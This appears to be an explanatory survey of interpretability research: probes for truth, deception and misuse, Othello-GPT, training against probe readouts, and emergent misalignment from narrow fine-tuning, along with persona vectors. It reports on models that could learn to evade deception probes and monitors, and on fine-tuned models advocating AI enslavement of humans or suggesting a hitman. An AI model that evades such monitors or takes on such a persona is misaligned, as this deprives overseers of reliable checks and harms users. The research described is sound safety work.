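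They then gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records the type of quote, calculated the change that would turn "double" into "single", and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

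Both models had only four layers, and the team calls the results preliminary. The successful edit also doesn't show that the two models use the same steps to get from the opening quote to the closing one, and related work gives a reason to doubt that they do. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make existing models' attention sparse through further training. In GPT-2, the sparse model's circuits overlapped with the original's by only about 40–50%. They are therefore an unreliable guide to the original model, though this doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the sparse version.

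### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to use interpretability while an ordinary dense model is still learning. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) describes current practice as guess and check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Under what the company calls intentional design, developers would look at what the model is about to learn from each training example and choose which parts to keep.

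Its example is a text that solves simple mathematics problems in the speech of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the directions $d_i$ from a sparse autoencoder and calculates

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token. A large $s_i$, positive or negative, means that the example is strongly relevant to feature $i$. Besides pirate speech, the features in this case included encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

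Deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire writes that other algorithms do work but doesn't explain them in the essay. It lists among its influences a form of preventative steering, a technique associated with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. It says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

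Its main published evidence concerns hallucinations, which are false claims a model makes up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, search the web to check factual claims made by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made Gemma more likely to produce the kinds that scored well.

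The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. It generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. The reduction had three sources:

| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its own text made it more accurate afterwards | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with the flagged claims | 13 |

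Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. With the same monitoring and its own untrained corrections, the original Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Training increased the reduction, apparently without much harm. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), and most standard test scores hardly changed, though one fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Scoring the responses with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its verdicts would affect both the training and the evaluation, although the team checked samples by hand.

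### Training against the readout

The usual objection to such methods is that they can invalidate the measurement they depend on. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can reduce the penalty by becoming honest, or by continuing to deceive while changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects it. The objection also applies to Amodei's hope that interpretability will serve as an independent test of finished models, because a test isn't independent if developers have already trained the model to pass it.

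Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the method fail this way. Its main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the text the trained model writes. The trained model can't raise its score by rearranging its own activations, because the score doesn't depend on them. It could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score as true, but Gemini's checks suggest that this wasn't the main effect. The reward probes also worked about equally well when Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's activations, though they tested this in only one training run. They accept that a model might learn to evade the probes under heavier training.

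To keep testing independent, Goodfire suggests that developers use fast methods such as sparse autoencoders during training and keep slower, more thorough ones for a final examination. It calls this proposal hypothetical and acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent things, so a model that had learned to evade one tool might evade others too.

Hallucination is a favourable case for the approach because Gemini could look up the facts and show that the model really had improved. If developers trained a model against a deception probe and the probe stopped flagging deception, they would have no similar way to tell whether the model had become honest or the probe had stopped working.

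## Probes: reading a property such as truth or deception from inside a model

A developer may not need to know how a model works to tell whether it is making up an answer. Goodfire detected Gemma's hallucinations with probes, which need very little extra compute because they read activations that the model computes anyway. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes how probes have moved from research into working systems. People now use them to check truthfulness, detect deception, flag high-stakes conversations and monitor live products for misuse.

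### A weighted sum and a threshold

Like a neuron, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs, here the activations $x_i$, plus a constant $b$. It then turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives 0.5 for a total of zero, and approaches 1 for large positive totals and 0 for large negative ones. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples by gradient descent, without changing the language model's weights.

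Real probes read thousands of activations. Here is a made-up one that reads two, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1:

| Statement | First activation | Second activation | Total | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| False | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| False | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The weighted sum separates the true statements from the false ones. Neither neuron could do this alone, since each has an activation of 1 for one true statement and one false one.

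A common score for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a true statement) gets a higher total than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking, like the one in the table, gives 1. Suppose a fifth statement is true but has activations of 0 and 2. Its total is −3, below both false statements, so the true statement has the higher total in only four of the six true-false pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

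Anyone who acts on a probe's output also has to choose a threshold. Recall is the share of positive examples above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples above it. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate, for instance at 1%, and report the recall. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful recall. For example, a deception probe could score 98 of 100 honest answers below every deceptive one and the other two above every deceptive one. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but any threshold that flagged at most one honest answer would miss all the deceptive ones.

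### Information the model may not use

A probe with a high score might have learned the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied this problem with probes that used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb. Such a probe could read grammar from the activations, or recognize each word and remember its usual label.

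Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared. No language model represents these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
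| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer of neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict grammar equally well, but the second can memorize almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changes the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. This may be because words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

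*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticizes the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best possible probe for the control task therefore just memorizes each word's label, so the control is rather unlike the real task. A probe could also pass this control and still rely on a shortcut other than memorizing words.

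Researchers can design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. To test for this shortcut, one control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

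Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing that takes an intervention.

### A board that nobody described

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They never gave the network the rules or a picture of the board.

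On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings, it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Hewitt and Liang showed that such probes can memorize, but the same kind of probe still got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so the low error rate depended mostly on what Othello-GPT had learned.

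For the causal test, the team adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. They then let the network continue and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas those from before the edit would have averaged 2.68. For boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have learned the moves for those positions from examples, so this is strong evidence that it uses the board it stores.

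Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate when trained to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

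Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc is then +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. To recover its colour, a probe would have to multiply the stored number by another that represents whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum of activations, but it can still tell whether a square is empty. The linear colour probes scored 75%, which is about what a probe would score by recognizing every empty square and guessing the colours of the discs, since about half the squares are empty on average over a game.

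The new directions also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

A designer might well have guessed that tracking the board would help a network predict legal moves. It would have been harder to guess that the network represents pieces by owner rather than colour, although this makes sense in hindsight because the rules are the same for both players. The first team looked for colours, as people would, so their linear probes failed even though the network encoded ownership linearly.

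### How the network works out the board

People have disagreed about whether Othello-GPT has a model of the game or a large collection of rules of thumb. The network can't track the board as a programmer would, by starting from the opening position and updating it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to carry out 60 updates one after another, and Othello-GPT has eight.

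*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found by an earlier team, that follows a simple rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is reasonable because the move probably trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But A4 could have been legal because of another line, so later parts of the network sometimes have to correct the neuron's output.

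Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules by trying to predict each neuron's activity from the board using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In one late layer, the answers explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detected patterns of discs that make a move legal.

The team then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability the network still assigned to the move. On the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where the pattern was present, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore roughly describe what the neurons do. But in most cases the move kept a fair share of its original probability, so other neurons must also help to identify it.

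There is also evidence of shortcuts late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the remaining squares are legal, so a simpler test may be enough. But editing the stored board changed the network's moves in late positions too, with only 0.11 errors on average.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that several other language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board, which supports the claim that they model the game. This is compatible with the view that they rely on rules of thumb, if "world model" means a stored board that the network uses and the rules are how it fills in that board. How the network fills in the board matters for predicting mistakes, because a patchwork of rules may fail on an unusual position, while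 a program that updates the board correctly will work on all of them.

### Harmful intent

Othello suits probes well because a short program can calculate the correct label for every square. Whether a user's request has harmful intent is much less definite. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a sparse autoencoder would help probes detect such intent in requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. A plain probe can use any accidental pattern in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few of the autoencoder's meaningful features to ignore such patterns and stay more accurate on new kinds of request.

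The probes' training set had 4,046 examples from two collections, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The harder test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources. It included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to comply) and harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

The plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the new kind. No single feature from the autoencoder could fit even the training examples well. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new prompts, by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had apparently lost some of the relevant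 information.

The autoencoder did help the team clean the training data. One of its best features for separating the two collections seemed to detect question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before running the comparison, so the plain probe also benefited from the autoencoder.

Other teams got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder probes sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, built probes for deception, and Smith and colleagues report that plain probes beat autoencoder probes there too. However,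 one team studying biological misuse found a slight advantage for autoencoders.

After these results, the DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had tested the autoencoders on detecting harmful intent, a practical task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability and that simpler methods can also attempt. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The team still expects autoencoders to be useful for exploring data and investigating puzzling failures, and says the harmful-intent result alone would not have changed its plans.

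The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thinks the experiment tested something else, because even a perfect dictionary of a model's features might not produce a better classifier. The labellers' idea of "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of those features. He also argues that a linear probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody learns anything from its direction. This seems right, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 is very useful for blocking harmful requests but doesn't show how Gemma recognizes them.

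### Probes in deployed systems

An almost perfect score on one set of new prompts doesn't mean that a probe will work on all of them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe calculates a score for every token and averages them:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

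The probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, which it had not seen in training. It misses attacks in long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens, so a large number of ordinary tokens can outweigh the attack. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2, well above zero. In a prompt with 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code, it is almost −1.

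Taking the highest running average in the prompt catches these attacks, but a single suspicious passage in a long harmless prompt can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues averaged over windows of ten tokens, gave more weight to the tokens that matter, and used the highest result.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless conversations about security |
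|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The chosen probe was trained only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. No method was best on every kind of input.

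When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate is a problem. The chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, then among a million prompts the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set their thresholds.

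They also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Drawing on this work, Google has since added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes from one set of mathematics problems to another within the same model. Ordinary probes had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the new set, while probes that describe activations by comparing them with reference examples reached 0.75. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a model has mixed up facts given in its prompt. In all six models tested, the probe detected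 these errors better than the model's own confidence did, even after researchers changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text, or the amount of interfering information. When they made two of these changes at once, the probe remained better in five of the six models.

Chips round numbers differently depending on how engineers run the model, which could make a probe less reliable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* tested 768 probes and found that these differences did no harm when the input was the same. Changes in the input matter much more, and developers mostly find out which ones break a probe by testing it.

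### What counts as a lie

Probes need labelled examples, and for some properties nobody can be sure of the labels. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so labelling a model's lies requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can label statements by whether they are true, but then the probe may learn some other property that usually goes with truth:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
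|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Two plus two is five | No | No |
| Napoleon was unusually short | No | Yes |

A probe trained on statements like the first two could be detecting either truth or popular belief. Adding examples like the third would separate the two, but it wouldn't show whether the model itself regards Napoleon as short. Asking the model doesn't settle that if it might lie. Researchers can also tell a model to lie and label its answers as lies, but a probe trained on those answers may be detecting the instruction rather than deception.

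Marks describes a harder case, in which one model might tell people what it believes is correct and another might tell them what it thinks they believe. The two behave alike whenever the person is right, and when the person is wrong, only someone who knows better can notice the difference. Data therefore can't separate them on questions that no human can answer. Editing activations worked well in Othello, where Li and colleagues could check the network's moves against the rules of the game, but it helps less here. Changing either what the model believes or what it thinks people believe would change its answer, and nobody would have an independent record of its beliefs to compare with that answer.

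Marks hopes interpretability can help where labels can't, and thinks most of its value lies there. In one experiment, he and his colleagues started with a classifier that relied on gender to predict people's professions from short biographies. They used a sparse autoencoder to find gender-related features and removed them by hand, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones. Another researcher in the same discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

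## Emergent misalignment: narrow training that changed behaviour broadly

Training examples are usually consistent with more than one way of behaving on other inputs, and developers may not know which one a model will learn. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then began to claim, in conversations unrelated to code, that AIs should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaving in ways that conflict with what a model's developers and users want.

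### Six thousand insecure answers

The first paper came out in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues), an article with new experiments, followed in *Nature* in January 2026. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security hole, which the answer didn't mention. In one answer, the code copied a file as requested and then gave every user of the computer permission to change it.

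After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as expected from its training data. The team also asked it eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model advised a user who had had enough of their husband to consider a hitman. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

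Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so further training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. In the second control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone isn't enough. A third model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so but didn't give malicious answers to ordinary questions, whereas the insecure-code model typically still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a loss of safety training. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent behind the training answers, as implied by the conversation.

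Betley's team found the result by accident. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before its publication showed it was "highly unexpected".

### How general the effect is

Other datasets produce the same effect. Turner's team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates between 27% and 35% for models fine-tuned on the same three subjects. Betley's team also produced the effect with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences, and it often added numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, leaving out the instruction to be evil. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers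 mostly when a question had the same format as the training data.

More capable models seem more susceptible. Training on the insecure code had almost no effect on weaker OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. The effect also appears in models never trained as assistants, so safety training can't be the only cause.

But the rates vary a lot, and nobody could have predicted a figure like 20% from the dataset alone. Some 2026 studies also found the effect less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping fine-tuning early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley's team had been less hopeful about early stopping because coding skill and misalignment both kept growing in their runs. *An Emergent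 Mirage* (2026) found that the results depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

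The team ran both versions on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features by adding the feature's direction to the activations. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The team looked at the texts that activated each of these ten only after identifying them this way.

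The feature with the strongest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

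This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning can make one of these more active. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, making a malicious character more active is one way to reduce the loss, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide some evidence for this. After reinforcement learning rewarded them for wrong answers, they sometimes called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

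In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

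The change was easy to reverse. After Wang's team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level. *An Emergent Mirage* also found very fast recoveries at first, but attributed them largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Length might help explain the recovery with health advice, which looks nothing like code, but it seems less likely to explain the recovery with secure code.

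A developer monitoring the toxic persona feature would also have noticed the problem earlier than one who only tested the model's answers. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was clearly more active, although the model still passed the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. However, someone still had to fine-tune the model first. The team also knew which behaviour they were looking for and used it to choose the ten features. Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward case for these reasons. But they found that the main features were among the 100 whose activation rose most on the training data alone, so an investigator without the test questions might have found them.

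### Why training prefers the broad solution

The persona account explains how a model could become broadly misaligned, but a model could also fit the training data by learning only to write insecure code.

A toy calculation shows how gradient descent can favour a broad solution over a narrow one. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad answers is $3g + s$ on code and $3g$ on everything else, where $g$ is the strength of a general bad character and $s$ is the strength of a habit specific to code. The factor of 3 reflects the model's already well-developed representation of the character, which lets small changes in $g$ have large effects. Starting from $g = s = 0$, fine-tuning on code pushes $3g + s$ towards 1. Gradient descent changes $g$ three times as fast as $s$ and ends at $g = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$. The tendency is now 1 on code and 0.9 on everything else, even though all the training examples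 were code. The narrow solution, $g = 0$ and $s = 1$, fits the data just as well but is about three times as far from the starting point.

Real models are far more complicated, but several findings from 2026 are consistent with this picture. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to push a model towards another solution, but none of the runs fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence, because their schedules may have missed a narrow solution.

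*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers found a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse. This also happens in the toy model. With four subjects, each with its own $s$, the tendency on everything else rises from 0.9 to 0.97, because one change in $g$ helps fit all four.

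Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They point out that a model told to be evil gives evil answers to all sorts of prompts, while a model fine-tuned on bad data does so mainly on prompts that resemble that data. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but a character that becomes more active on prompts resembling the training data would produce the same pattern.

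Their other objection is harder to answer. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different bad data shared nearly the same "misalignment direction". Li's team found high similarity between medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical directions) but none between medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). They then removed directions from a model that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice:

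| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.3% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

A developer who relied on the wrong direction would have made the model worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a set of partly shared directions, with each kind of training data using a largely different one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests models for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and describes why narrow fine-tuning generalizes so broadly as an open question.

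### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, introduced a method from Anthropic that aims to forecast such changes before fine-tuning. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts). Researchers need only a written description of a trait to find its vector. Persona vectors also influenced Goodfire's intentional design.

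Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the procedure. The researchers write two opposite instructions, one to be evil and one to be harmless, and have the model answer the same questions under each. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. The evil answer is to take the cash and return the wallet empty. Another model scores every answer, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over all its tokens. The persona vector is the average for the evil answers minus the average for the harmless ones:

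$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations makes the model behave more evilly, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, the researchers run the model on each training prompt $x_i$, once with the answer $y_i$ from the dataset and once with the answer $y_i'$ that the model would have given anyway. They then measure how far the two differ along the persona vector, on average:

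$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i) - h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A large positive value is a forecast that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait. The same calculation for single examples shows which ones to remove.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0). If the answers in a dataset average (1.8, 4) and the model's own answers average (1.2, 1), then $\Delta P$ is 0.6. The second number differs by 3, but this doesn't affect the forecast because the persona vector's second entry is 0. If that number stood for recklessness, the developer would have to think of checking for recklessness and use a second persona vector to notice the difference.

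*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) suggests that this limitation matters in practice. It compared a small model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, without specifying a trait to look for, and found one direction that dominated the misalignment. That direction's cosine similarity to persona vectors made in advance was only about 0.17. Unrelated directions usually score close to zero in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the connection is real, but moving the model one unit along the dominant direction would move it only about 0.17 units along a persona vector.

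### How well the forecasts work

Li's team tested a related forecast, which also uses only the model's activations before fine-tuning. They averaged the activations for the prompts in a bad dataset and measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to the nearer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean distance ranked the prompts perfectly. Without the fine-tuning, it averaged −0.07.

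The team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Both choices probably make the forecast look more accurate than it would be for a single new prompt. Even a small change to a question, adding random tokens, changed the answers a great deal, but distance hardly predicted how. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but nobody can fit such a direction before fine-tuning.

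This forecast also assumes that the data is harmful, so it can indicate where misalignment will appear but not whether it will. It uses only the training prompts, and a dataset that paired the same prompts with secure code would give exactly the same distances.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of fine-tuning on a model's behaviour can be predicted. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and tested each for 16 failures, such as deception and sycophancy. This produced over 5,000 questions of the form "Will this dataset make this model noticeably more sycophantic?" They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so a forecaster had to predict the behaviour of a new model fine-tuned on new data.

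Leading language models did badly when asked for forecasts directly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

A more structured method reached 0.80. One AI inspected the dataset and reported any harmful patterns, and another rated how strongly the data pushed towards each failure. A simple formula fitted to earlier results combined these ratings with how common the failure was in other fine-tuning runs and how often the model already showed it. The most useful input was the highest rating for any failure, even if the question was about a different one. This rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that increased, which fits the other evidence that harmful data tends to have broad effects. It also means the forecaster is better at recognizing a dangerous dataset than at predicting its exact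 effects.

The method got about 70% of cases right in a test where half were real failures. That could help a developer decide which datasets to examine first, but it is not accurate enough to replace testing the finished model. The team measured failures with multiple-choice questions. Using the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset improved models' scores on those questions, but a test with open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit.

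All the datasets in the benchmark had 1,000 examples, and all the training consisted of imitating answers. The benchmark didn't test forecasts for reinforcement learning or for training a model from scratch. Persona vectors also can't be extracted before training from scratch, because they come from the activations of a model that can already write coherent answers.

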